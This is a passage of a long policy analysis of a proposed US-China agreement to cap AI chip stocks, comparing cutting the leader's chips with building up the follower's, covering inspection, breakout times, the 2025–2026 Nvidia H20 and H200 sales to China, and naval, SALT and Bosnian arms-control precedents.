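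Money looks like a smaller obstacle. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of Kokotajlo's interview, puts the initial hardware for Plan A in the single-digit billions of dollars and the extra cost of each new data center at perhaps 0.1–1%. The follower would add 8.5 million H100e under leveling up, worth about $280 billion at the prices used earlier, and 0.1–1% of that is $0.3–2.8 billion.

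An even cheaper check is to measure a chip's response time to servers in known places, which limits how far away the chip can be. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates that software to do this would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The method works only while a chip is switched on and connected, so it could not confirm that a stored surplus was still in its warehouse. Visits could confirm this, but IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes them as effective, labor-intensive and best kept for high-risk cases. That advice is about export controls, whereas an agreement between rivals would treat almost every large site as high-risk.

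### Could inspectors find 98.5 percent?

The 1.5% figure for hidden chips comes from Plan A, which estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. Astral Codex Ten explains that most chips are in giant data centers that use as much electricity as a power plant produces, and that inspectors could trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The summary of Kokotajlo's interview similarly puts about 99% of AI computing in large data centers that states could declare.

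A single worldwide percentage can hide a large gap in one country. Astral Codex Ten applies the 98.5% figure both to all existing chips and to China's alone. If inspectors missed 1.5% of China's roughly 2 million H100e, 30,000 would be unaccounted for. If they missed 1.5% of the world's stock, the total would be 225,000, and if all of those were in China, inspectors would have found only 89% of the Chinese stock.

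Smuggled chips make the estimate harder to believe, because customer records stop being reliable once a chip leaves the legal market. Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 smuggled H100e, more than 4% of the world's stock. To leave only 225,000 H100e missing, inspectors would have to find every chip that wasn't smuggled and about two thirds of those that were, or 86% if the true figure is 1.6 million. That may be possible, because many smuggled chips probably sit in large data centers and the Chinese government could require their owners to declare them. But it would depend on Chinese cooperation, which Plan A is supposed not to assume.

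*Additional research for Plan A* says that members of the AI Futures Project had different intuitions about secret projects and remain substantially uncertain. A commenter quotes the team's median estimate that China could divert 1.5 million H100e if it began a year before the deal, with an 80% range of 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's computing. Both figures can hold only if the world has more than 100 million H100e, so they must refer to a much later and larger stock than today's. A reply notes that the 1.5 million is before any detection. Even so, it equals the entire common cap in the worked example, which illustrates how much harder inspection could become if an agreement starts late.

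Any such percentage would also be hard to check, because inspectors can count the chips they find but need to know how many exist to calculate the share. Factory records could supply that total for Nvidia. For Huawei, outsiders rely on estimates with wide ranges, so the United States would have to trust Chinese records or leave a large allowance for error.

### When inspection itself is a threat

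States might reject even a perfect inspection system. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it helps an enemy attack. Sometimes no amount of monitoring meets both requirements, and the states keep arming even though an agreement would leave them better off. Coe and Vaynman found evidence of this in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

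A chip register would create this difficulty because a list of every large data center is also a list of targets. Scher and colleagues see this partly as a benefit. They want states to concentrate their chips in fewer places so that other states can watch them more easily and, if necessary, disable them. A government that plans to comply would be reassured by its rival's exposure but endangered by its own.

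Leveling down would leave states more exposed to attack. At 100,000 H100e per site, a state with 1.5 million H100e has 15 data centers to protect, while a state with 10 million has 100. An attacker could destroy most of the smaller stock much more easily. Spreading the chips over more sites would reduce that danger but make them harder to inspect.

Inspectors might also learn secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement. A version of the draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* warns that access to chips could reveal military secrets or sensitive user data, and proposes different methods for sites of different sensitivity (*Article VII*, on verifying chip use). This risk is lower under leveling down, because inspectors can count chips, or watch a machine crush them, without learning what anyone used them for. Under leveling up, they would have to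 monitor the use of 20 million H100e closely enough to notice a breakout within days. Network taps and chip security features are meant to make this possible without exposing the data, but they are among the methods that still need the most development.

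## What the leader and the follower gain and lose

Even with perfect inspection, each government would sign only if it expected to be better off than without an agreement. The leader would lose most of its chips under leveling down, and under leveling up it would lose the time it now has to respond to a breakout by the follower. The follower would get parity for free under leveling down, but under leveling up it would have to pay for the chips, the data centers and the power to run them.

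### What each side has without an agreement

Without an agreement, the American lead in chips may well grow. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated in a 2026 report on automated AI research that the United States leads China by 50–100 to 1 in producing AI computing power but only by about 10 to 1 in access to it. China closes some of the gap by buying chips under license, smuggling them, renting American chips in the cloud, and possibly having foreign foundries make chips for its front companies. IFP thinks the American advantage could be well over 100 to 1 if the United States closed these routes and tightened its controls on chipmaking equipment.

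The lead in AI capability is much smaller, about eight months by IFP's estimate. Raising the computing advantage from tenfold to more than a hundredfold would add only several months, and stopping Chinese companies from training on the outputs of American models might add another seven months. In the best case, the lead would exceed two years. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the company that makes the Claude models, similarly argues that the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months.

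On these figures, a leader that accepts parity gives up a lead of about eight months now and the chance of a lead of one or two years later. Both organizations are campaigning for tighter controls, so they may be optimistic about what controls can achieve.

### How the two routes compare

The table uses the worked example, in which the forbidden project needs 12 million chip-months and each side takes four months to detect a breakout and respond.

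| | No agreement | Leveling down | Leveling up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's chips (H100e) | 10 million, free to grow | 1.5 million | 10 million, frozen |
| Follower's chips (H100e) | 1.5 million, free to grow | 1.5 million, frozen | 10 million, then frozen |
| Leader's margin if the follower breaks out | +4 months at first | +4 months | −2.8 months |
| Follower's margin if the leader breaks out | −2.8 months at first | +4 months | −2.8 months |
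| Main cost to the leader | A dangerous race | 8.5 million H100e and the income from them | Its relative lead and its bargaining power |
| Main cost to the follower | A dangerous race, from behind | Further growth | Paying for 8.5 million H100e |

A leader that mainly fears a secret project in the other country does better by giving up its own chips, since leveling up would make the follower's breakout much faster. One that mainly fears economic loss would choose leveling up, because its companies could keep everything they have bought. But it would lose its main source of leverage, because once the follower has the chips, the leader can no longer offer them or threaten to withhold them.

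The follower's security improves only under leveling down, but in exchange the follower would have to stop expanding its computing while it is still at a low level. Chinese companies want much more computing than they have. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million units of a less powerful Nvidia graphics card in 2026, at a combined list price above $35 billion, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

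Leveling up would cost the follower about $280 billion at the prices used earlier. Some of that would buy things that outlast the agreement, such as power plants, buildings and experienced staff. Chip factories would be the most valuable, but the follower would get them only if it made many of the chips itself, which would take far longer than buying chips.

Both sides would also gain time to make their systems safe, and this benefit doesn't depend on chip counts. *total research transparency would be nice*, a forum post about Plan A, describes the plan's basic bargain as one in which each country can take that time without worrying that the other will cut corners and race ahead. The benefit is larger if the margins are positive, since a government that could not stop a breakout in time would still have to worry.

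### What the companies stand to lose

Leveling down would burden a few American companies first. In late 2025, American cloud providers were investing seven times as much in AI data centers as their Chinese competitors, and Goldman Sachs projected a ratio of nine to one by 2027, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Chinese companies have less to lose, and neither leveling down nor leveling up would take away the chips they have.

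Some American chips would no longer be needed under an agreement that ended the development of new models. IFP reports that the leading AI companies now use more of their computing to develop new models than to serve the public. If a company used half its chips for development, it could give up that half and still serve all its customers. An 85% cut would leave it with only 30% of the capacity it had used to serve customers.

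Nvidia's interests differ from those of its customers because it earns its money from new sales. China once provided 13% of its revenue, and Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, estimated that China's AI market would be worth $50 billion in 2026 (Khaleej Times, *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms*, 2026). Leveling up would open that market until the follower reached the cap, but it would also freeze the much larger American market.

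At the moment, Nvidia can do without sales to China because it cannot meet demand elsewhere. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that new American restrictions could cut Nvidia's data-center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in 2027. According to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), interim chief executive Colette Kress expected no effect on total revenue because other customers were waiting for the chips. IFP objects to the sales because of the same shortage, since each chip sold to China is one that an American organization can't use. This objection would largely disappear under leveling up, because American organizations would be at their limit and could buy only replacements.

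American cloud providers might still oppose a Chinese buildup. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that large chip exports would let Chinese companies build data centers abroad that compete with American ones, which they have not yet done on a large scale.

### Who has to give something up first

Under both routes, the leader makes the first substantial concession. The follower has no surplus chips to destroy, so it can offer only a freeze and access for inspectors in return. It might also break its promises. IFP observes that a state can gain by claiming to manage the risks of AI while secretly not doing so.

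One reply is to make the change in stages, each conditional on compliance so far. American export law already allows something similar. Phillips-Robins (2025), in *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China*, explains that the Commerce Department can set the number of chips a license covers and the date it expires, withhold the next license until Beijing meets a condition, and revoke a license at any time. The Trump administration used this power in the Middle East. It announced partnerships involving millions of chips in May 2025, but approved the first shipments only six months later and limited them to 35,000 chips.

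Revoking a license doesn't affect chips that have already arrived. Suppose the leader in the example levels the follower up in 17 tranches of 500,000 H100e. After three tranches, the follower has 3 million H100e and could finish the project in four months, exactly the time the leader needs to respond. If the follower cheats after the fourth tranche, the leader can suspend the other 13, but the follower could still finish the project before the leader responds.

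Under staged cuts, by contrast, the follower would have to keep its promises for most of the process without getting any real protection. If the leader destroys its surplus in 17 batches of 500,000 H100e, its own margin stays at four months throughout, but the follower's becomes positive only after the fifteenth batch. A suspension clause, which lets one party stop its concessions if the other cheats, also works better for the leader. At Nvidia's 2026 rate of production, the leader could replace all 8.5 million H100e in about four and a half months if the agreement had left the factories running.

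Any such clause needs a way to decide when a party has cheated. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, objects that the plan details how each country could destroy the other's computing but hardly mentions procedures for deciding which uses to permit. If destruction is the only penalty, a government may ignore a small violation because the response would be far worse than the offense.

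#### Building before the baseline date

Governments that expect a cap have a reason to build before it is calculated. Leveling up to the leader's stock would reward the leader for buying quickly. If the leader bought six months of Nvidia's 2026 output, its stock in the example would rise from 10 million H100e to about 21.5 million, and the common cap would rise with it. Each side's breakout time would then fall to less than three weeks. Under leveling down, the follower would have the incentive to build. If it added 1 million H100e before the deadline, the cap would rise to 2.5 million and both margins would shrink from four months to less than one month.

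Negotiators could remove the incentive by setting a baseline date earlier than its announcement. Each party would then have to give up anything it had added since that date. But inspectors would have to reconstruct past stocks from records, which are poor for smuggled chips. Chips bought before a new rule also remain useful after it takes effect. According to *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026), DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, probably trained its 2025 models partly on Nvidia chips imported before the United States tightened its controls in 2023.

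#### When the follower expects to catch up anyway

Suppose parity is worth 10 to the follower, and accepting inspection and limits subtracts 4 from its payoff. Building up to the leader's level subtracts 2, whether the follower does so under an agreement or alone. Leveling down is then worth 6 and leveling up 4. If the follower tries to catch up alone and succeeds with probability *q*, its expected payoff is 10*q* − 2. It should refuse leveling up if *q* is above 60% and leveling down if *q* is above 80%.

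With these invented numbers, even a fairly confident follower would accept leveling down. But if lost growth under the lower cap reduced its payoff by another 2, both thresholds would be 60%. China's confidence in its chip industry therefore matters as much as the industry's actual prospects. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the South China Morning Post that this confidence was the biggest change since 2022, in an article carried by The Korea Times as *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). The same article reports that the research firm TrendForce expects Chinese suppliers to take nearly 80% of China's AI server market in 2026. Because that market is short of chips, such a large share is compatible with Huawei making less than 4% of Nvidia's output.

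The leader can be overconfident too. If Washington expects its lead to widen and Beijing expects it to close, neither has much reason to sign an agreement, even though at least one of them is wrong.

### The sale of Nvidia chips to China

The closest real case of a permitted buildup is the sale of Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips to China in 2025 and 2026. These sales were trade policy, with no common cap, no limit on American chip stockpiles and no treaty inspections, but they show how both governments behaved when the leader offered the follower chips.

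Nvidia designed the H20 AI chip to comply with American export limits. The Commerce Department halted exports of the chip in April 2025 and reversed its decision in August, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia resumes production of AI chips for sale in China*. Nvidia had promised Chinese customers about 700,000 H20s. Beijing then told companies to stop buying them, citing security concerns, which left Nvidia with thousands of finished chips at a packaging company in the United States (The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban*).

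In December 2025, Trump approved sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. A formal rule in January capped exports to China and Macau at half the number of chips shipped to American customers, required independent testing in the United States, and made Chinese buyers follow screening procedures. The chips also had to pass through the United States, which collected a 25% tariff (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, 2026).

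Chinese officials held emergency meetings and considered making companies buy a set ratio of Chinese chips with every H200, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). China agreed in January to import several hundred thousand H200s, but buyers later held back because of government guidance. Officials reportedly worried about hidden vulnerabilities, since every chip had to pass through American territory (Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*). In July, they indicated that companies could import limited numbers for training but should favor Chinese processors for running models.

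The number of chips shrank at each stage:

| Stage | H200 chips | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Possible under the January rule | Up to 2 million | Phillips-Robins and Tan |
| Licensed by the United States by May 2026 | Up to 75,000 for each of about 10 companies | Khaleej Times |
| Expected Chinese approvals, as reported in July | Possibly fewer than 200,000 | CNA |
| Delivered to several large internet companies by November | About 10,000 each | CNA |
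| Waiting in Hong Kong in November | About 600,000 | CNA |

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200s and related chips to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on October 25, but the chips did not necessarily enter mainland China. On November 17, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them and did not explain why. A day earlier, the Trump administration had moved to restrict chip sales to foreign data centers that planned to give Chinese companies remote access (The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*).

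An H200 is similar to an H100 with faster memory, so the chips waiting in Hong Kong equal roughly 600,000 H100e, or about 30% of China's estimated stock. Beijing was keeping most of them out, though Chinese companies evidently wanted them. By the end of October, mainland sellers were asking more than $900,000 for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier.

Beijing's refusal might have been a negotiating tactic. The Council on Foreign Relations considered this almost certain when China blocked the H20, and Washington approved a better chip a few months later. But Beijing held that chip back too. It may have been waiting for Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips, though a long-term preference for Chinese suppliers explains its behavior at least as well.

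American policy also gave China little reason to depend on American chips. Within 20 months, Washington stopped H20 sales, allowed them again, approved the H200 and then tightened other rules. Under leveling up, the power to suspend deliveries would reassure the leader, but the follower would depend on a supplier that could cut it off halfway through the buildup. If the follower therefore insisted on making its own chips, the buildup would take about a decade at Huawei's 2026 production rate.

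### Should the United States keep its lead?

The Council on Foreign Relations argues that Huawei's weakness shows that the controls are working. Even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, it would make less than half as much computing power a year as Nvidia. But three million H200s, divided equally among four Chinese companies, would let each build a data center three times as powerful as the largest operating in late 2025. A few concentrated purchases could therefore narrow the gap between the leading developers much faster than one would expect from national totals.

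Anthropic wants a large lead for two further reasons. It fears that the Chinese Communist Party would use the most capable AI for repression and military advantage. It also expects a close race to push companies into releasing models without proper safety tests, which agrees with the models of close races discussed earlier. Its paper notes that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers, which compete with Anthropic, had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. The ChinAI newsletter's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses the company of being unwilling to consider evidence against its views on China.

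Anthropic and IFP both say that a large lead would put the United States in a stronger position to negotiate. That is plausible, but leverage produces an agreement only if the leader is willing to trade some of it away. IFP recommends using the US-China dialogue to develop shared guidelines and prepare for verification, but none of its 23 recommendations involves cutting the American chip stock or letting China's grow.

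Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent* (2026) defends looser controls by arguing that AI progress had plateaued by February 2026. Later evidence contradicts this. IFP describes rapid growth in the software tasks that models can complete, and in April Anthropic released a model to selected partners that helped Firefox's makers fix more security flaws in a month than in all of 2025. The paper also argues that controls exclude American suppliers from a huge market and leave it to Chinese competitors, and this commercial argument doesn't depend on a plateau.

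Phillips-Robins and Tan propose a middle course that takes the administration's decision to export chips as given but limits the number so that the United States keeps 8 or 9 times as much computing power as China. Congressman John Moolenaar would allow sales only while the ratio is at least 10 to 1. Both rules preserve a gap instead of closing it, but they require counting China's chips, as a common cap would, and that count is disputed. Phillips-Robins and Tan put the current ratio between 9 and 12 to 1, so Moolenaar's rule might allow sales. Under the earlier estimates of about 11 million H100e for the United States and 2 million for China, it would forbid them.

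The effects of a counting error could also last for years, because chips stay in use that long. Phillips-Robins and Tan warn that if the government updated its estimate only once a year, one mistake could distort a year's orders. Leveling up in tranches would face the same problem.

Kokotajlo wants other companies and countries to catch up, because he thinks a few companies or one government with far better AI than everyone else could seize enormous power. He expects them to catch up mainly through slower development and published research, so his principle supports equal AI capability more than equal chip stocks. He also suggests that the United States regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. He argues that slowing American progress would also slow Chinese developers, because they rely heavily on American advances. If he is right, the leader risks less by moving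 first than comparing chip stocks alone would suggest.

### What the two governments have said

After the September summit, Trump said the United States was at least a year ahead of China and would keep its lead. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). This counts against the claim that a large lead makes cooperation easier, because Trump treats the lead as a reason to share less. He is more flexible about older hardware, and suggested in November that China might be able to buy Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced (CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*).

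Chinese officials have asked mainly for an end to restrictions. Former Biden administration officials say that in AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, the Chinese side tied progress on safety to the removal of American export controls. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said Chinese officials did not raise the controls in the AI talks of September 2026. After the summit, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the two countries should not "adopt a defensive posture towards each other" in AI. Chinese accounts of the summit call for relations based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity."

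None of these statements accepts or rejects equal limits on chips. They fit leveling up better than leveling down, since only leveling up would let China import or build much more. But China has declined chips it was free to import, and it has not said what inspection it would allow in return for more chips.

Beijing may see little urgency. Kuo Yu-jen, a political scientist in Taiwan, thinks Xi's aim at the summits was "to keep dragging things out and keep talking" (*As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand*, 2026). The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero sees more pressure on China and says it needs to stop a spiral of new export controls. China's Commerce Ministry has threatened countermeasures against the November restrictions, but Xi has kept relations with Trump warm while a trade truce runs until January (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option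 to contain chip row*).

Domestic politics could also block either route. The technology analyst Paul Triolo thinks neither government will acknowledge progress on chip controls, because anything that looks like a concession is too sensitive at home. Trump's room to make concessions narrowed further in November, when the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Destroying most of America's AI chips or helping China acquire more than 8 million would clearly be a concession.

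## Parity reached by permitted buildup

Some arms control treaties have let a weaker state build up to an agreed level, as leveling up would. In 1930, for example, Britain agreed that the United States could build more cruisers. Other treaties only recorded the result of an earlier buildup. In 1972, the United States accepted limits that reflected missiles the Soviet Union had already built without permission. The British decision is the better precedent for leveling up, because Britain agreed to it while still ahead.

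### American cruisers after 1930

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 gave Britain and the United States equal limits on battleships and aircraft carriers but did not limit the number of smaller warships. Navies then competed to build cruisers, especially of the largest size allowed, 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns, according to Pen & Sword's *Warships After London*. Britain, which had a worldwide empire to patrol, finished the decade well ahead of the United States in cruisers.

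The London Naval Treaty of April 1930 set limits on cruiser tonnage that would apply at the end of 1936.

| Cruisers (tons) | United States | Britain and its dominions | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy (guns above 6.1 inches) | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 |
| Light (smaller guns) | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 |
| Total | 323,500 | 339,000 | 208,850 |

The American total was 95% of the British one. The United States could give up each of its last three 10,000-ton heavy cruisers for 15,166 tons of light cruisers, which would have brought both totals to 339,000 tons. The negotiators had in effect agreed on an exchange rate between two kinds of ship, as H100e provides one between kinds of chip.

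Eden Camp's *The London Naval Conference* explains that the treaty set limits above what some powers had, and that the United States began building cruisers to make up the difference. The United States had about 70,000 tons of light cruisers and could double that. The treaty also limited how fast countries could build. According to the text held by the National Library of New Zealand, Britain could complete only 91,000 tons of replacement cruisers before the end of 1936, apart from those already under construction. The United States could not start its last three heavy cruisers before 1933, 1934 and 1935 respectively. There were no inspectors, but each government had to report a ship's size and guns to the others within a month of starting it, and large ships in a yard were hard to hide.

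The United States was slow to use its allowance. According to a later U.S. Senate document, the Senate passed one naval bill by 44 votes to 21, but the House did not act on it. Building picked up only in 1933, when President Franklin Roosevelt took $238 million from a fund for unemployment relief to pay for 32 ships. At the end of that year the navy had 1,038,660 tons of warships, or 88% of the 1,186,000 tons the treaties allowed. But 288 of its 372 ships were old enough to be replaced under the treaties, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Genesis Modern Navy* (1966). The navy's modern ships totaled 708,550 tons, only 60% of the allowance.

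The Vinson-Trammell Act of March 1934 set the authorized size of the U.S. Navy at the treaty limits (U.S. Congress, 1934). It allowed for 102 new warships over eight years, according to the encyclopedia article *The Vinson-Trammel Act*. In his *Statement Regarding the Signing of the Vinson Navy Bill*, Roosevelt (1934) stressed that Congress had approved building "up to and not beyond" treaty strength and that the law did not order any ships. Congress still had to fund construction each year. By 1937, the navy was building three aircraft carriers, ten cruisers and 41 destroyers, along with other ships.

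In 1936, Congress provided money for two replacement battleships, but only if the president found that another party to the London treaty had started building one of its own. The condition appears in a presidential statement reproduced by the online archive ibiblio.

Britain did not match the American buildup. Its worries in the 1930s were Germany, Italy and Japan, and it had little reason to fear a war with the United States. Japan saw the buildup differently, because it was closer to equality than the treaty provided for as long as the Americans left their tonnage unbuilt. Each new American ship moved Japan back towards its official share of about two thirds in cruisers. *Full Strength of Naval Treaties*, a January 1934 press report from Washington held by Papers Past, predicted that Japan would ask for parity the following year. Japan announced in December 1934 that it would leave the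 Washington treaty, and the limits on fleet size expired two years later.

The United States had stayed within the treaty limits while they lasted. In July 1940, with most of Europe at war, Congress authorized another 1,325,000 tons of warships (Naval History and Heritage Command, *Naval Expansion Act, 19 July 1940*), more than the treaties had allowed for the entire navy.

### Germany's 35 percent

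The Anglo-German Naval Agreement of June 1935 let Germany build its navy up to 35% of British tonnage. Britain offered parity only in submarines. The Treaty of Versailles had limited new German warships to 10,000 tons each and banned submarines. If Germany had built every surface ship Versailles permitted at the largest permitted size, it would have had 108,000 tons. At the British limits of the time, 35% came to about 420,000 tons, nearly four times as much.

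Hitler had already broken the military terms of Versailles in several ways, so Britain was choosing between a limited German buildup and an unlimited one. RGS History's *Britain, France, the Germans, Continental Wars and the Perils of Diplomacy* (2015) calls the resulting naval treaty "a limitation of expansion agreement." The British government hoped to avoid another naval race like the one before the First World War, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Joachim von Ribbentrop after the Conclusion of the German-British Naval Treaty*. The talks took only two weeks.

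Under a separate rule for submarines, Germany accepted a limit of 45% of British submarine tonnage for the time being, but the notes the governments exchanged gave it the right to full equality, provided its whole fleet stayed within 35% (NavWeaps' *Note from the UK Secretary of State for Foreign Affairs*). Germany was able to commission its first new submarine eleven days after signing because it had secretly prepared the parts while Versailles was still in force, so part of the buildup the agreement permitted had already happened.

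Britain had no right to inspect German ships and relied on what Germany reported. Germany began building the battleship *Bismarck* in 1936 and declared its displacement as 35,000 tons, the treaty maximum for a battleship. Its real displacement was about 41,000 tons. British officials could see that Germany was building a battleship but could not measure its displacement.

In late 1938, Germany claimed its right to equality in submarines, and Hitler denounced the whole agreement on April 28, 1939. Germany argued that it had accepted the ratio on the condition that Britain would follow a friendly policy (WW2DB's *Memorandum from the German Government denouncing the Anglo-German Naval Agreement*). Britain replied that the agreement was expressly permanent (WW2DB's *Memorandum from His Majesty's Government Replying to the German Memorandum*). By then Britain had guaranteed Poland's independence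 and Hitler had approved plans for a much larger fleet. When he withdrew, German shipyards were still building towards the 35% limit on surface ships, so it had hardly begun to restrain them. Germany went to war four months later with 57 submarines.

### Soviet missiles and equal ceilings

In 1961, the Soviet Union had only a tenth as many intercontinental missiles as the United States. It caught up without any agreement that permitted the buildup or set a level at which it should end. By 1972, it had 1,618 launch silos finished or under construction, while the United States had 1,054, the number it had reached when it stopped building in 1967.

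The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks produced a five-year Interim Agreement, part of SALT I, in May 1972. It froze silos at these unequal numbers but allowed some growth in submarine launch tubes. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, the United States could go from 656 tubes to 710 and the Soviet Union from 740 to 950, but each had to dismantle an older launcher for every tube it added. The Soviet Union used its whole allowance within a few years, while the United States used none of its own.

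*Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of American notes from the time, argues that Washington accepted fewer launchers than the Soviet Union because it had no plans to build more land-based ones, so the Soviet lead would have grown without a freeze. The United States was also putting several warheads on each missile, which would raise the number of warheads on its Minuteman missiles from about 1,100 to 2,100. The agreement limited launchers but not warheads. An AI agreement that capped chips while algorithms improved would have the same gap.

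Both sides used satellites to verify the agreement and promised not to interfere with the satellites or hide launchers. Silos were well suited to satellite verification because they do not move. The United States wanted to ban missiles on mobile launchers because they were hard to verify. When the Soviet Union did not agree, the United States declared that it would consider deploying them inconsistent with the agreement's aims, according to the Aerospace Corporation (2021).

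Many senators disliked the unequal numbers. Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington State, sponsored an amendment to the resolution approving the agreement. The amendment, which Congress passed in September 1972, asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not leave the United States with lower limits on intercontinental forces than the Soviet Union. The American lead in warheads and bombers did not satisfy Jackson's supporters. This is a bad sign for any AI agreement that tries to equalize breakout times by giving the side with better algorithms fewer chips.

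Later negotiators gave both countries the same ceilings. These figures count land-based missile launchers, submarine tubes and heavy bombers together.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Vladivostok accord, November 1974 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| SALT II, June 1979, final level | 2,250 | 2,250 |
| Forces declared in June 1979 | 2,283 | 2,504 |

At Vladivostok, President Gerald Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev also agreed that each side could put multiple warheads on no more than 1,320 of these launchers. Satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried, so the *SALT Two Joint Draft Text* of November 1975, held by the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, has a separate protocol on verifying this limit. The final treaty counted every missile of a type tested with multiple warheads as carrying them.

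The equal ceilings permitted very little buildup. The Vladivostok ceiling allowed the United States 117 more launchers than it had in 1979, but the United States did not add them. SALT II would have required the Soviet Union to remove about 250 launchers and the United States about 30. The ceilings mainly made two roughly similar forces formally equal. The Senate never voted on SALT II because President Jimmy Carter asked it to postpone the debate after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Both governments said they would respect the main limits anyway, and they largely did until the United States deliberately exceeded one in 1986.

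### Bosnia after 1995

In Bosnia, outside powers cut the stronger side's weapons while arming the weaker side. The war began in 1992, when the Yugoslav army left most of its weapons in Bosnia to Bosnian Serb forces. A United Nations arms embargo on the whole region then made it hard for the other side to catch up. By 1995, Bosniaks (Bosnian Muslims) and Bosnian Croats had formed a Federation, and Croatia's new army and NATO air strikes had helped shift the balance in its favor. The Dayton peace agreement of that year kept Bosnia as one country with two armies, one belonging to the Federation and the other to the Serb entity, Republika Srpska.

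#### Ceilings and cuts

The Dayton agreement first barred the parties from importing any arms for 90 days and heavy weapons for up to 180 days, according to the Office of the High Representative's *Agreement on Regional Stabilization*. It also set default limits in case they could not agree on their own. Yugoslavia, by then only Serbia and Montenegro, could keep 75% of its original stock, while Croatia and Bosnia could each hold an amount equal to 30% of that original stock. Within Bosnia, the Federation could hold twice as much as Republika Srpska. The resulting 5:2:2 ratio among Yugoslavia, Croatia and Bosnia roughly followed population.

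The Florence Agreement of June 1996 adopted that ratio for tanks, armored vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. It borrowed much of its design from the CFE Treaty on conventional forces in Europe. Both Bosnian armies had to cut their artillery, but in most other categories only Republika Srpska had to cut, and the Federation could add weapons.

| | Outside estimate of stock, 1995 | Ceiling | Verified cuts by November 1997 | Delivered by the American program |
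|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federation tanks | 135 | 273 | 0 | 87 |
| Federation armored vehicles | 80 | 227 | 0 | 124 |
| Federation artillery | 1,500 | 1,000 | 2,219 | 176 |
| Republika Srpska tanks | 330 | 137 | 280 | 0 |
| Republika Srpska armored vehicles | 400 | 113 | 52 | 0 |
| Republika Srpska artillery | 1,600 | 500 | 1,731 | 0 |

The estimates come from the Arms Control Association's *Parties Complete Weapons Reductions Under Balkan Arms Control Accord*, and the cuts and deliveries from the International Crisis Group's *A Peace, or Just a Cease-Fire?* (1997). Each army destroyed more artillery than outsiders thought it had owned, and was still allowed to keep hundreds of pieces. The estimate for Serb armored vehicles may have been far too high, since it implied cuts of 287 and inspectors verified 52. A balance calculated from the published figures would have contained errors in both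 directions. Estimates of a Chinese chip stock that nobody has counted could be wrong in similar ways.

The parties carried out 185 inspections during the 16 months of cuts. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) supervised, and its inspectors matched weapons to units by serial number. NATO's peacekeepers made their own rougher counts, which were similar. Officials from both organizations thought 100 or even 500 heavy weapons might still be hidden, but these were probably in poor condition and too few to matter.

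#### Arming the Federation

The American program, Train and Equip, was meant to make the Federation strong enough within a year to deter a Serb attack. Bosnia's president, Alija Izetbegovic, had refused to sign the Dayton agreement without it. Many members of Congress also wanted it, partly because they felt the embargo had punished the war's victims and partly because a stronger Federation might let American peacekeepers go home.

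A study for the Pentagon estimated the cost at $740 million to $860 million. By late 1997, the program had provided about $400 million in weapons and training. The United States gave 45 tanks, 80 armored personnel carriers, 15 helicopters and 116 large howitzers, along with rifles and other light equipment. The United Arab Emirates and Egypt sent most of the other heavy weapons, and several other mainly Muslim countries contributed money or training. A private American company staffed by retired soldiers did the training.

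As conditions for the aid, Washington required the Federation to expel Iranian and other foreign fighters, pass a law to unite its Bosniak and Croat forces, and comply with the Florence limits. American officials held back weapons that had already arrived until the Federation took further steps. After delivery, the heavy weapons stayed on Bosniak territory and their ammunition on Croat territory, so neither partner could easily use the weapons alone.

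#### The dispute with Europe

European governments refused to take part in the program. They thought it contradictory to bring weapons into a country whose armies were supposed to be destroying them, and argued that any balance should come from reductions. Serbia's president, Slobodan Milosevic, took the same position. Five months after Dayton, American officials had still not persuaded their European counterparts to support the program, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Would Sending Arms to Bosnians Help Keep Peace?*. But a British diplomat in Sarajevo conceded that stability required a military balance, according to the same newspaper's *Backup Plan in Bosnia*.

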